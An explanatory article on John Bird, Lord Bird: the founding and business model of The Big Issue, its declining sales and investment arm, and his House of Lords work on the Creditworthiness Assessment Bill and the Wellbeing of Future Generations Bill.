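# John Bird (Lord Bird): from The Big Issue to the House of Lords

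## The Big Issue and its social enterprises

John Bird, Lord Bird, is a British social entrepreneur who founded The Big Issue with the businessman Gordon Roddick in 1991. The Big Issue is a street paper, a newspaper or magazine that homeless or poor vendors buy at a discount and resell for income. The company behind it is a social enterprise, a business that trades to serve a social purpose and puts its profits towards it. Since 2015 Bird has also sat in the House of Lords, the UK's unelected second chamber, as a life peer, a member whose title does not pass to his children. He is a crossbencher, so he belongs to no party group and takes no party instructions on voting. Much of his work there has been on private member's bills, which an individual MP or peer can introduce but which rarely become law without government time and support.

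Bird grew up in a poor London Irish family in Notting Hill. According to *Lord John Bird*, a profile by the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, he became homeless at five, lived in an orphanage from seven to ten and went to prison in his teens. He learned to read, write and print in custody, and later set up a small printing business in London. Bird writes in *My mum's toughness helped me start The Big Issue* that in the summer of 1991 he was a "common printer" who had only ever employed one person.

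### From New York to Trafalgar Square

The idea and money came from Roddick, who had founded the cosmetics chain The Body Shop with his wife Anita. In 1990 he met a homeless man selling a paper called Street News outside Grand Central Station in New York. In Big Issue's 25th-anniversary history, Roddick recalls the man telling him that the cash was welcome but the human contact mattered more. In a later column for Big Issue, Bird instead stresses that the man sold papers to make money without getting into trouble. Both reasons have remained part of the case for the magazine.

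Roddick chose Bird over an experienced editor because he thought that dealing with rough sleepers, some of them aggressive, called for somebody tough who knew that life. The two had met in an Edinburgh pub in 1967, when Bird was on the run from the police. Bird was reluctant. He had a family and a business, and he would have preferred Roddick's help in starting a publishing house. Roddick paid him a daily wage to study whether a London street paper could work, and by the end Bird believed that it could. He then had three months to hire a team and produce a first issue. Phil Ryan, a musician who became deputy editor, negotiated with the Metropolitan Police over the vendors' right to sell on the street.

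The Big Issue launched on 11 September 1991 at St Martin-in-the-Fields, the church on the corner of Trafalgar Square. Bird and his colleagues had visited the places where homeless people slept, and many had promised to come. The BBC and ITV were on their way, but *The remarkable story of the Big Issue 35 years on* (Barker, 2026) recounts that only five vendors turned up.

Recruiting more vendors was slow and sometimes dangerous. Rough sleepers kicked and spat at the delivery van, and organised begging gangs resented the competition. Bird has said he used some of Roddick's money to pay hard men, several of them former soldiers, to protect the operation. By June 1992 the magazine was selling 150,000 copies but still losing £25,000 a month. Roddick gave Bird three months to break even or close, and the magazine broke even in time. The Body Shop put in £500,000 over the first three years, so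 the business Bird would later present as an alternative to charity had needed a rich and patient backer before it could support itself.

### How a vendor earns money

Vendors are independent sellers, not employees. The company gives each one an official badge and a pitch, and they choose their own hours. They collect magazines from a local office or distribution point, or in some areas have them delivered. They pay £2.50 a copy, sell each for £5 and keep the difference, as Big Issue's guide for readers explains. The company puts the £2.50 back into the enterprise, including services such as financial advice, housing support and sales training.

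A vendor who buys 20 copies for £50 and sells them all takes £100, making a profit of £50. Selling 12 brings in £60, for a profit of £10. Selling ten only covers the outlay, and selling fewer means a loss. Vendors buy their stock before they sell it, so they bear the cost of unsold copies unless the office agrees to take them back. As independent sellers, they also have no guaranteed wage to fall back on after a bad week.

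At the start, vendors bought each copy for 10p and sold it for 50p. They paid £1.50 and charged £3 in 2021, then £2 and £4 in 2022. In November 2025, Big Issue North's *Seasonal Price Increase* (2025) still gave £2 as the regular wholesale price and reserved the £5 cover price for thicker Christmas issues. A February 2026 article by Big Issue Invest gives the UK prices as £2.50 and £5. The vendor's margin has therefore grown from 40p to £2.50 a copy, while the vendor's share of the cover price has fallen from four fifths to half.

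The model also relied on passers-by carrying coins. Only 9% of UK transactions used cash in 2024, according to Big Issue Group's *Impact Report 2025* (2026). The group has given card readers to 1,550 vendors since 2018, and in 2025 it introduced FumoPay, which lets customers pay by scanning a code, without a card machine. More than 300 vendors have used it to collect over £91,000. The group estimates that accepting cashless payment could raise a vendor's yearly income by up to 18%.

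Bird prefers trade to charity first as a way to keep people out of crime. In *Lord John Bird MBE*, an interview by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, he describes the magazine as "creating a way for people to earn money without getting into trouble". William Herbert, one of the first vendors, was sleeping rough, begging, shoplifting and drinking heavily when he began to sell in Covent Garden. At first he spent the profit on drink, but nobody would arrest him for earning it. He later gained confidence from having to look customers in the eye. The founding staff thought that soup kitchens and hostels treated the symptoms of homelessness and left people where they were, a view reflected in the organisation's motto, "a hand up, not a handout".

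### The street-paper network and the Foundation

The Big Issue began as a monthly, went fortnightly in 1992 and weekly in 1993, and added editions for other parts of the UK. In 1994 it helped to found the International Network of Street Papers, an association of similar titles. By Big Issue's count, more than 120 titles worldwide have followed its example. Some share its name, including the Australian and South African editions, which Big Issue's own history dates to June and December 1996. The Australian and South Korean editions also sell to vendors at half the cover price. Australian vendors now buy copies at 4.50 dollars and sell them at 9, and South Korean vendors buy at 2,500 won and sell at 5,000.

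In November 1995 Bird launched The Big Issue Foundation, a charity that linked vendors to help with housing, health, money and addiction. The Big Issue thus combined trade with charity, because vendors could earn an income from their first day, but income alone did not secure a tenancy or treat an addiction. Big Issue Changing Lives, a non-profit-style company in the group, now offers vendors this kind of support. Since 2022 a separate business, Big Issue Recruit, has coached people who face barriers to work and matched them with employers. It helped 194 people into new jobs in 2025.

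### Big Issue Invest

The group's other main business, Big Issue Invest, is a social investor. It provides organisations with loans or equity, seeking a social result as well as repayment or a return. CSaP dates it to 2001, but an article by Big Issue on its investment work says it opened in 2005. The article explains the earlier date by tracing the business to Social Brokers, a scheme Bird started about ten years after the magazine's launch to find finance for social businesses that ordinary banks would not lend to. Big Issue Invest opened with Nigel Kershaw as its first chief executive and money from the bank HBOS and a government fund.

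Kershaw describes an even earlier precedent in *Celebrating 20 years of Big Issue Invest*. In the early 1990s, other homeless people were mugging vendors for their takings, so staff began to keep the money in the office safe overnight and record it in a little book. Vendors started to save, and somebody pointed out to the staff that they were in effect running a bank.

Big Issue Invest raises its capital from pension funds, charities, companies and public bodies, and none from magazine sales. Applicants go through an initial screening and then a closer examination of their finances and purpose, often with help preparing for a loan. Successful applicants receive between £20,000 and £4 million, and further advice afterwards. Their repayments can then fund a return to investors, who risk losing their capital as they would with other investments.

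Big Issue Invest recently agreed to lend £3.2 million to Great Oaks College in west London, which teaches young adults with learning difficulties, so that it could buy and refurbish its own premises. In 2023 the college had received two years' notice to leave its site. It could not get a mortgage, and it had no building to offer other lenders as security. Most loans are far smaller, such as the £60,000 that the Newquay Lighthouse Project borrowed to open a seven-bed house in Penzance for women recovering from addiction.

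Big Issue Invest reports that it invested £9.4 million in 50 organisations in the year to March 2025, up from £2.7 million in 13 the year before, and that its total investment passed £100 million in May 2025. The group's latest report still gives the total as £100 million, across 600 organisations. Mishcon de Reya gives a figure of £400 million, but the company's own count is safer to use.

It is harder to measure what Big Issue Invest's money achieves than where it goes. Its *Impact Report 2024/25* (2025) credits the 139 organisations in its portfolio with supporting 1.9 million people, from residents of supported housing to users of online information services. Kershaw distinguishes the 10,000 people the organisations work with from the 1.9 million more they "reach". The report has firmer evidence on whether the finance was needed. Among borrowers, 67% called it essential to achieving their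 goals, and 43% had no other investor.

### Falling sales

The magazine's circulation fell while the investment arm grew. At its peak the magazine sold 300,000 copies a week, according to *30 big years of The Big Issue* (2021), a history by the trade newsletter Flashes & Flames. By 2017 weekly sales were down to 83,073, though Big Issue welcomed that figure at the time as a third year of growth. Sales then fell to 57,059 in 2022. The latest audited figure, from *The Big Issue* (2026) by ABC, the body that certifies British magazine sales, is an average of 41,539 an issue for 2025, about a seventh of the peak.

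| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audited circulation per issue | 57,059 | 41,539 |
| Vendors during the year | 3,637 | 3,316 |
| Vendors' combined earnings | £3.76 million | £3.3 million |
| Average earnings per vendor | about £1,030 | about £1,000 |

The Big Issue's circulation may have fallen more since 2022 than the figures show, because its 2025 figure may count some readers twice. Ponsford (2026) reports in *New subs technology helps Spectator reach 198-year sales high* that changes to ABC's rules have let many magazines double-count readers who take both the print and digital editions.

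Big Issue Group's own count for 2025 is 1.57 million copies sold, or roughly 30,000 a week. At a margin of £2 each, vendors would earn a little over £3.1 million from those sales, close to the £3.3 million the group reports. The 1.57 million therefore probably covers only street sales, with subscriptions and other sales making up the rest of the audited total. In the year to March 2020, about 4,000 vendors sold 3.2 million copies.

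An average of £1,000 a year comes to about £19 a week, which is too little to live on. But the average is a poor guide to what a regular seller makes, because it includes people who tried the work only briefly. About a quarter of the 2022 vendors were new that year. The fall in total earnings is clearer. Around 2021, Big Issue put vendors' combined earnings at about £6 million a year, nearly twice the present sum.

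### Does selling the magazine lead anywhere?

Some of the earliest critics of The Big Issue ran other street papers. Publishers in the United States in particular objected that it was too commercial and glossy, and that homeless people had little part in writing it. Smaller papers feared that it would drive them out when it entered their cities. Bird answered that a business could be both profitable and ethical. Vendors benefit from a magazine that strangers want to read, because they have already paid for their copies, but the complaint about who writes it is fair, since professional journalists produce it.

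A more serious doubt is whether selling the magazine gets people out of homelessness or only makes it more bearable. Herbert was still selling it 25 years after he started, with time in prison and some failed jobs in between. When the anniversary history suggested that this might mean the whole idea had failed, he called that a misunderstanding. He had a flat, paid his bills, rarely drank and was back in touch with his family. Bird has replied to the doubt with examples of people who moved on. In a column for Big Issue, he remembers a vendor who became a chauffeur, and a young woman named Tracy who took her A-levels with help from her customers, completed a degree and found a job. These examples show that some vendors move on, but not how often it happens.

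In the organisation's surveys, 75% of the people it supported in 2025 reported an improvement in their housing situation, and 76% reported better mental health. But they were answering the organisation that was helping them, and some would have seen an improvement anyway. The number of vendors who received each kind of help is more informative. In 2025, the group supported 1,266 vendors with health and wellbeing, 757 with money or digital access, and 270 with learning and employment. It supported only 84 with housing, fewer than 3% of all vendors.

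Big Issue has also cited an Australian study which found that vendors' earnings saved the government there three times their value. It multiplied £144 million of British vendors' earnings by three to estimate a saving of £432 million for the UK. This assumes that earnings save the government proportionally as much in the UK as in Australia, where benefits and services differ. The estimate also measures public spending, which can fall while a vendor remains homeless.

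The number of vendors who leave homelessness is now an incomplete measure of the magazine's success, because since the 2000s people in other kinds of financial trouble have also been able to sell it. The group's report describes Paula, a 21-year-old mother from Romania who already had a home with her husband's parents. She could not find ordinary work because she had little English, no formal qualifications and two small children. She values selling the magazine for the flexible hours, the company and money of her own.

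The group now describes the magazine as an "emergency intervention", a quick, legal source of income for people in crisis. It is raising money for a digital product that young people would sell in their own areas. It also wants Big Issue Invest to put more into early childhood and youth employment, so that fewer people ever need to sell the magazine.

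## Appointment to the House of Lords and first campaigns there

Bird says he decided to enter Parliament one night in 2013. He told the online magazine Air Mail that people had long praised him for thinking outside the box, and that he realised this was because the box, Parliament, was not working. He applied for a seat in the House of Lords, and says it took about two years to get in.

### How he got the seat

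Bird's application went to the House of Lords Appointments Commission, an independent body that the prime minister set up in 2000. The Commission vets the political parties' nominees for propriety, without judging whether they would make good peers, and selects non-party peers itself. The prime minister decides how many it may select, and in 2012 set a limit of two a year. By August 2013 the Commission had recommended only 63 people from about 5,000 nominations, according to its *Annual Report October 2011 to September 2013* (2018).

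According to the same report, the Commission chooses people on merit and their ability to contribute significantly to the work of the House. It also looks for independence, integrity and experience that would widen the range in the House. An older and fuller list, in Hansard's *HL Deb 13 May 2002 vol 635 cc1-2WA* (2002), adds a record of significant achievement, some understanding of the constitution, enough time for the work and independence from any political party. A small panel now sifts the applications and interviews the strongest candidates. Bird told Air Mail that he had never been good at forms or interviews.

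Two sitting peers, Baroness Morris of Yardley and Lord Alton of Liverpool, nominated Bird. Big Issue announced that the Commission had chosen him for his experience of poverty and prison and for his work as a social entrepreneur. The Commission's chairman, Lord Kakkar, said in the Select Committee on the Constitution's *Corrected oral evidence* (2017) that much of the expertise on such questions came from people who had studied them academically, and that the Commission wanted somebody who had lived through them.

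Kakkar's evidence also helps to explain Bird's two-year wait. The Commission announced Bird and three others together in October 2015, and those four places were its allowance for 2013 and 2014. Part of his wait may have been for the list to come out.

Sources disagree about when he joined the Lords, because joining takes several steps. The Commission published its list on 13 October 2015, as UK Parliament's *New members of the Lords announced* (2015) confirms. He became a peer on 30 October, when the Queen created his title, Baron Bird, of Notting Hill, according to the London Gazette (2015). He took the oath in the chamber on 7 December, with Lord Alton and Lord Hope of Craighead as his supporters, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 7th December 2015* (2015), a copy of Hansard, the official record of debates. He gave his maiden speech on 26 February 2016, the year in which Big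 Issue's *Lord Bird’s Office* wrongly says he entered the House.

### Why he belongs to no party

Bird has identified with both the left and the right. In the 1970s he was a member of the Workers' Revolutionary Party, a small Trotskyist group. In March 2007 he announced that he would run for Mayor of London as an independent, and published a manifesto in May. He withdrew that October, saying he would instead start a movement against social injustice on the model of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. He later said the Conservatives had first asked him to be their candidate and he had refused. In 2010 he told the Daily Express that he was "really a working-class Tory", and that he would love to be a liberal but could not stomach liberals' gullibility.

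In his maiden speech, Bird told the Lords that being a working-class Tory "did not work very well", though Air Mail still described him as one in 2021. He said he had given up on parties because he wanted to help the people he had grown up with, including drug users, drinkers and the long-term unemployed, and believed that no party could get them out of trouble.

He had to sit as an independent anyway, because the Commission selects only non-party peers. Independence has let him look for allies in every party, but it also means he has no party to find time for his bills or bring out votes for them.

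### The maiden speech

Bird made his first speech, printed in full in Parallel Parliament's *Friday 26th February 2016* (2016), in a debate on a bill about NHS charities that would also secure Great Ormond Street Hospital's royalties from *Peter Pan*. Peers normally declare any interest in the subject, but Bird declared "an ignorance" because he knew little about hospital trusts. He backed the bill because he disliked the idea of ministers overseeing charities, then spoke for most of his 13 minutes about his own life and The Big Issue.

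He thanked the probation officer who had encouraged him to read and write when he was ten. He also thanked Baroness Wootton, who in 1958 became one of the first four women to sit in the Lords and who had dealt with him repeatedly in court. She put him on probation at ten, sent him to a remand home at 13, and moved him at 15 from a boys' prison to a reformatory so that he could learn to read.

Bird said that when somebody asked how he had got into the House of Lords, he replied, "By lying, cheating and stealing". It got a laugh, but he was making a serious point about education, which he explained six years later in Parallel Parliament's *Crime, Reoffending and Rehabilitation Debate* (2022). School had been little more than babysitting for children of his class, he said, whereas he learned something each time the police caught him. He objected that the state had taught him to read only after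 he broke the law. But he did not claim that prison generally works. In the same speech he complained that the country spends £4 billion on prisons, largely to warehouse people who then go back to crime.

Bird recalled that when The Big Issue began, 501 organisations were working with homeless people in London. They offered everything from acupuncture to somewhere to wash clothes, but no way to earn money, which he blamed partly on charity law. When The Body Shop's foundation studied the idea of a street paper, every homelessness organisation it asked objected that the vendors would spend the money on drink and drugs. Bird answered with the magazine's usual case for earned income.

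He turned to prevention only at the end, after a signal to wind up. By prevention he meant acting on the causes of poverty before people become poor. He said society should stop people from falling and get those who do fall back up as quickly as possible. His one example was Big Issue Invest, which had invested in 320 social businesses and charities so that fewer people in the next generation would end up selling the magazine, in prison or in hospital emergency departments.

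In this first statement of the argument, Bird gave a principle and an example. He did not say what the government should do differently, what it would cost or how anyone could tell that a scheme had kept people out of poverty. He had also just told the House that there was nothing wrong with poverty so long as people could get out of it, and that it would leave them stronger. That view is hard to reconcile with wanting to prevent poverty, and the two are compatible only if the real harm lies in getting stuck in it.

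Peers praised the speech. Lord Patel, a fellow crossbencher who spoke next, called it "astounding, eccentric, and I hope not to be repeated", to general laughter, and summed up Bird's life as "poverty to purpose". Lord Cormack, a Conservative, said Bird was a good advertisement for an appointed House and thought it highly unlikely that such a man would ever have reached the House of Commons. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, for Labour, took up Cormack's point about the appointed House. The health minister, Lord Prior, praised Bird's "muscular approach to charity".

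New members can expect a warm welcome, so the compliments are weak evidence of how far peers agreed with him. Those who went beyond his life story picked out self-help and "a hand up", which were already familiar from the magazine, but nobody took up the argument for prevention.

### The Creditworthiness Assessment Bill

In June 2017 Bird introduced a private member's bill on a much narrower problem, the price that tenants pay for credit. Before lending, a bank or shop usually checks how the applicant has handled earlier debts. Paying a mortgage on time builds a good record, but rent is not a loan repayment and often did not appear on a tenant's credit file, so lenders could see a tenant who had paid in full for decades as an unknown risk.

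Bird opened the debate in Parallel Parliament's *Second Reading* (2017) by telling peers that being poor is "incredibly expensive". Baroness Grender, a Liberal Democrat, said in Parallel Parliament's *2nd reading (Hansard)* (2017) that a social tenant who had never missed a rent payment might pay between £300 and almost £1,000 more for a washing machine than somebody with a mortgage. Campaigners call such extra costs the poverty premium. In *Let’s end this credit rip off, and puncture the poverty premium, together*, Bird recalled his mother repeatedly returning to the same doorstep lender and wrote that families who depend on expensive credit can pay double or triple the shop price.

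The bill would have required the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates lenders, to make them consider an applicant's history of paying rent and council tax, but it would not have obliged them to lend. According to UK Parliament's *Creditworthiness Assessment Bill*, the requirement was meant to help particularly with mortgages.

Big Issue Invest, part of Bird's own group, had already worked with Experian, a credit reference agency, on a scheme to add tenants' rent payments to their credit files. But a voluntary scheme helps only tenants whose payments are reported to the agency, and only if lenders take those payments into account. The bill addressed the second problem by requiring lenders to do so.

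The government did not want that duty. Ministers thought it unwise to impose more regulation on lenders, according to The Negotiator's *Bird’s bill to make rental payments part of tenants’ credit histories*. The government's minister, Lord Bates, asked for a "market-based solution", according to Big Issue's *Lord Bird’s Creditworthiness Assessment Bill progresses after second reading*.

This argument has some merit, because if rent records do show who will repay, lenders can make money by using them and should not need a law. But landlords have little reason to report payments when few lenders look at them, and few lenders will look at them while the records cover too few tenants to justify adapting their systems. A legal duty could have solved this problem.

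At committee stage in May 2018, peers raised a harder problem, that records which help reliable tenants can also reveal which tenants have fallen behind. One peer, in Parallel Parliament's *Creditworthiness Assessment Bill [HL]* (2018), pointed out that council tax arrears were rising and asked Bird to promise that people in arrears would not be worse off. Baroness Thornton, a Labour supporter of the bill, replied in Parallel Parliament's *Creditworthiness Assessment Bill [HL] Debate* (2018) that the bill was no "silver bullet" and that individuals could opt out.

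An opt-out gives people in arrears only limited protection, because lenders may start to treat a missing record as a bad sign if most reliable tenants share theirs. Peers also discussed having the regulator review how the new rules affected borrowers, which could have shown whether this was happening.

The bill nevertheless passed through the Lords without amendment. It cleared its report stage on 9 July 2018 and its third reading the following week, then went to the Commons, where the Conservative MP and former education secretary Justine Greening sponsored it. UK Parliament dates the Commons version to 12 September 2018. The bill lapsed there when the parliamentary session ended in 2019. Bird had won support from several parties, but that was not enough to pass the bill without the government's help.

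### Dealing only with emergencies

If the bill had passed, it would have lowered the cost of being poor and, at best, made poverty easier to escape, but it would have done little to stop people from becoming poor. Bird had a similar complaint about Parliament as a whole, telling Air Mail in 2021 that most peers lean towards giving poor people relief and that few laws are designed to move them out of poverty. But he also sought relief himself. That same day he was preparing to ask the Lords for £360 million to cover tenants' rent arrears as pandemic support ended.

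He put the complaint most clearly in March 2024, during a debate on recalling released offenders to prison. He said that when he visits Pentonville prison in London, he asks the inmates how many did well at school, and only a couple put up their hands. Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Justice Act 2003 (Suitability for Fixed Term Recall) Order 2024 Debate* (2024) records his conclusion that "we cannot deal with the emergency just by dealing with the emergency". On this view, Parliament was debating what to do with adults whom earlier decisions about schools and poverty had failed as children.

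Lord Bellamy, replying for the government, called Bird's speech "full of common sense". But a minister's agreement in a debate does not commit the government to addressing the causes of the next emergency. From 2019 to 2022, Bird had already tried to make long-term thinking a legal duty through the Future Generations Bill.

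## The Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill

Bird told the Lords in 2021 that he had "nicked" his Future Generations Bill from Wales. The bill would have made public bodies across the UK set long-term objectives, examine how new policies might affect people decades later and show how much they spent on prevention. Four versions came before the Lords between October 2019 and July 2022. One passed the House, but none became law.

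### The Welsh Act

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 came into force in April 2016. Its seven goals are for Wales to be prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, to have cohesive communities, and to have a thriving culture and a growing Welsh language. Public bodies must publish and act on objectives that serve these goals. According to Big Issue, the Act covered 44 bodies, including the Welsh ministers.

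Baroness Wilcox of Newport, a former leader of the city's council, explained the rest of the system in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2020). Public bodies have to consider the long term, prevent problems, coordinate their objectives, work together and involve other people. Each council area also has a public services board to deal with problems that no single body can solve. Wilcox chaired Newport's board, which wrote a five-year plan that included skills, safe green places and sustainable travel.

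The David Hume Institute's *The Future Generations Act in Wales and beyond* (2020) describes the commissioner as a guardian of future generations' interests. Sophie Howe became the first commissioner in 2016. Baroness Andrews, a Labour peer, told the Lords that Howe had asked for more power. In Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2021), Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, said that the Welsh Act's duties may be too vague for a court to enforce and that the Act has no proper mechanism for enforcing them.

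Supporters credit the Act with some large decisions. Lord Wigley, of Plaid Cymru, said it had led the Welsh government to declare a climate emergency in 2019 and to think harder before spending on roads. The climate declaration is a weak example, because the House of Commons made one within days without any such law. The roads example is better, since the Welsh government announced a freeze on new road schemes in June 2021. Lord Aberdare, a trustee of the National Library of Wales, said the library was sceptical at first but then found it useful to consider what it did for future generations. He called the results so far "relatively modest".

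### The first two versions

Baroness Jones of Moulsecoomb, a Green peer, introduced the first version of the bill for Bird in October 2019, but it lapsed because of the general election that December. Its long title, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Well-being of Future Generations Bill [HL]*, already listed a UK commissioner, a joint committee of MPs and peers, impact assessments and reports on preventive spending.

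Bird introduced the second version on 8 January 2020. Its long title, in UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2020), added requirements for companies to consider their effect on the country's wellbeing and for public bodies to pursue wellbeing through their contracts.

At the bill's second reading on 13 March 2020, ten days before the first Covid lockdown, Bird spoke mostly about good intentions that had gone wrong. One example was the Rent Act 1965, which protected tenants from slum landlords. He said it had also led landlords to sell up, which left poor people with fewer homes to rent and pushed them towards social housing.

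Most speakers supported him, but two raised practical concerns. Baroness Brady, a Conservative, doubted that making medium-sized and large companies report on wellbeing would change their behaviour, because companies are practised at writing such reports. She thought pressure from investors and pension savers would work better. Aberdare pointed out that the Welsh Act covered 44 bodies, while Bird's bill would cover every public body in the UK and many companies as well. He suggested starting with fewer organisations.

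Lord True, the Cabinet Office minister, said the government could not support the bill as it stood. He had reservations about creating a new public body and new duties, and said a committee would also need to examine the commissioner's power, the role of the courts and the effect on companies. Bird replied that ministers could treat the bill as a menu and need not take everything on it. The pandemic then held up private member's bills until the next session, according to Big Issue.

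### The 2021 redraft

Bird brought the bill back on 20 May 2021, redrafted to win Conservative support. He admitted at second reading that he was trying to keep the government onside by being nice to it and never telling it off. The text in UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* leaves out the duty on companies, which had troubled Brady and True, and replaces the single commissioner with a commission.

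| | January 2020 version | May 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing goals | The public helps to set them | A national consultation lasts up to nine months, then ministers set the goals with the approval of both Houses |
| Impact assessments | Public bodies publish them | They cover changes in spending, tax or policy and look at least 25 years ahead |
| Preventive spending | Public bodies account for it | Public bodies sort spending into three types and explain any failure to raise the preventive share |
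| Futures and forecasting report | A report on future trends and risks | A report within a year of each general election, with every department's plans for the risks |
| Guardian | One commissioner | A commission, advised by a panel of at least 50 citizens |
| Joint committee | Included | Six MPs and six peers, who can examine any bill |
| Companies | Medium-sized and large companies report on their effect on wellbeing | No duty |
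| Public contracts | Public bodies use them to pursue wellbeing | No specific duty |
| Office for Budget Responsibility | Absent from the long title | Tracks progress towards the goals and warns the Treasury of long-term risks |

The foundation FDSD helped to draft the bill. Its *wellbeing of future generations* still lists a duty on companies, but the bill's 2021 text contains no such duty.

The redraft removed burdens from business but, at 44 clauses and two schedules, did little to answer Aberdare's call for something simpler. One existing minister in each department would gain a duty to promote future generations' interests. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent economic forecaster, would have to estimate the likelihood of severe downturns and of "total economic collapse". The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, would report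 every five years on how well public bodies were following the law.

### Closing a hospital under the bill

Bird's favourite example was the closure of the large mental hospitals in the 1980s. He argued that the promised community care was never properly provided, and that many former patients ended up on the streets or in prison. Suppose a health department subject to the 2021 bill proposed a similar closure.

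The department would already have its own objectives, published within six months of the last election or change of prime minister. One might be to improve the mental health of people with severe illness. When it proposed the closure, it would have to assess the likely effect on those objectives over at least 25 years, or explain why it did not need to. If it expected harm, it could go ahead with the closure after publishing a plan to reduce that harm, perhaps by paying for supported housing.

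Under the bill, a department's annual draft budget would divide its planned spending into three categories: spending that creates the conditions to avoid a problem, spending that stops an existing problem from getting worse, and "acute" spending that only manages the consequences. Supported housing might fall into either of the first two categories, and emergency beds for people in crisis into the third. The department would choose how to categorise its spending and justify its choices.

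If the closure needed legislation, the joint committee could propose amendments. The commission could review the department and recommend more housing, for example. The department would have to take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendation, unless it had good reason to refuse or chose another course. Either way, it would have to publish its answer. After six months the commission could investigate, and it could apply to the High Court if it found the department had broken its duties. Members of the public could sue as well.

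This procedure would have put the department's forecast and promises on record, but it might not have stopped the 1980s closures. A hopeful official could have written a reassuring assessment by assuming that community care would get its money. When the money failed to come, the bill would have relied on somebody noticing and then on the commission or a court being willing to act.

Two peers thought Bird had chosen a poor example, because the old hospitals were terrible. He replied that he had visited relatives in them and would never defend them. He was complaining that the government had closed them and put nothing in their place.

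### The arguments in the Lords

The bill's second reading on 25 June 2021 had 36 speakers, according to Lord Watson of Invergowrie, who spoke for Labour (Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022)). Nearly all of them praised the bill's aims. Lord Moylan, a Conservative, said it was a bad bill and that somebody should say so.

He called the bill "avowedly anti-democratic". He said its explanatory notes amounted to an essay on why democracy could not be trusted, and that its many new mechanisms would stop people from voting for what they wanted. Lord Shipley, a Liberal Democrat, answered that the bill would help people to understand what today's decisions would do to later generations. His description fits the impact assessments, but not the power to take a department to court.

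Moylan also thought the bill unnecessary. He argued that earlier generations had built sewers and cleaned up the air without such a law, and that the investors who built the Victorian railways needed them to run for many years to recover their money. Bird replied that the railways had "run into the sand" by 1936, when Stanley Baldwin had to nationalise them. In fact, Clement Attlee's government nationalised the railways in 1948. In any case, a later state takeover would not show that the original investors had ignored the future.

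Investors look far ahead when they expect to collect the returns. A railway company can sell tickets for a century, but nobody can charge children for keeping them out of homelessness. Moylan's sewers were public works, and Bird wanted governments to show that kind of foresight more often. He told the House that half of all the environmental damage ever done had happened in the previous 50 years, while public concern about the environment was growing.

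Lord Lilley, another Conservative, accepted the bill's central principle that people should meet their present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs, but he objected to putting it into law. He argued that climate policy was already making poor people pay to benefit richer descendants. He said that people in developing countries would be six times richer in a century even on the most pessimistic assumptions in the Stern review of the economics of climate change.

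Lord Whitty, a Labour peer, had answered a similar argument in the 2020 debate. He said economists used to assume that growth would give later generations the means to solve their own problems, but that climate change and the loss of species would leave them with much bigger problems. This weakens Lilley's case but does not refute it. The bill told public bodies to balance short-term needs against long-term ones, but gave them no rule for deciding how much a poor person should give up now for somebody in the future who may be better off.

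Whitty wanted the Treasury to change its existing rule for discounting future benefits, under which government appraisals count a benefit for less the later it arrives. He said that at the 3.5% rate he cited, a benefit 20 years away would shrink almost to nothing. He exaggerated, since £1,000 of benefit would still count as about £500, though at the earlier rate of 8% it would have counted as only about £215. A lower rate would have affected thousands of spending decisions, but the 2021 bill did not address the rate.

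Other critics said that the biggest events come as a surprise, and Lord Flight, a Conservative, cited Covid. His party colleague Lord Bourne of Aberystwyth replied that the government had rehearsed for a flu pandemic in October 2016, found that it had too few ventilators and done nothing about it. In that case the government had an adequate forecast but did not act on it, which supports the bill's demand that departments publish plans as well as predictions.

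Lord True, again speaking for the government, repeated that it shared the bill's aims but could not support its mechanism. He doubted that courts could enforce such duties. He said a powerful commission might let departments "off the hook" by doing their long-term thinking for them, and that members serving seven years might entrench one view of the future. In its guidance, the Treasury already told officials to consider the wider social value of public spending.

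Thomas took the opposite view of the courts. He said elections and short-term pressures would always win without duties that somebody independent could enforce. Lord Browne of Ladyton, for Labour, had asked True in advance to name the government's alternative. True pointed to the Treasury guidance, a forthcoming white paper on levelling up and that month's G7 summit. All three reflected some concern for the future, but none gave citizens a way to challenge a minister who ignored it.

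### Would it have bound elected governments?

Lilley began his speech by saying that attempts to bind future Parliaments are futile. He was right about the constitution, but the bill did not try to bind them. It excluded both Houses from its definition of a public body, and a later Parliament could have repealed the Act by an ordinary vote.

The bill would have bound governments, though more loosely than Moylan suggested. Each new government's departments would write their own objectives. Ministers would set the national goals, which both Houses would have to approve. A department could reject the commission's recommendations if it gave good reasons. The prime minister would choose the commission's members, with Parliament's approval. Baroness Garden of Frognal, a Liberal Democrat, worried that this would give the prime minister too much influence.

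Clause 6 gave the bill its force by requiring public bodies to "meet" their objectives. Experience in Wales had persuaded Thomas that a weaker duty would achieve too little. If a department missed its objectives, a court could fine it or order it to act. A new government would inherit its predecessor's goals and need both Houses' approval to change them.

A minister who won an election could still change course, but might have to do it openly, by revising the department's published objectives or asking Parliament to change the law. This is a real but fairly mild constraint on an elected government. Ministers could weaken it further by writing objectives so vague or easy that no court could find they had missed them, which would bring back the problem Thomas had found in Wales.

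### Why the bill stopped

Many peers had looked forward to improving the bill in committee, but none put down an amendment. On 10 November 2021 the Lords agreed to skip the committee stage. The bill completed its third reading on 4 February 2022 and went to the Commons without the detailed scrutiny its supporters had asked for.

Simon Fell, the Conservative MP for Barrow and Furness, sponsored Bird's bill in the Commons, where he had introduced similar legislation in the week of the Lords' second reading. The Commons scheduled a second reading for 6 May 2022, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended on 28 April.

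The bill failed in the Commons partly because of the calendar and partly because the government did not support it. In June 2021 Lord Brooke of Alverthorpe, a Labour peer who supported the bill, had predicted that ministers would offer kind words, reject it and find no time for it in the Commons. Big Issue also expected the bill to face more difficulty in the Commons than in the Lords. Bird said at third reading that some departments liked the idea very much, but the government's position did not change.

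He introduced the bill again on 8 July 2022. According to UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022), this version kept the 2021 long title and got no further than its first reading before the session ended in October 2023.

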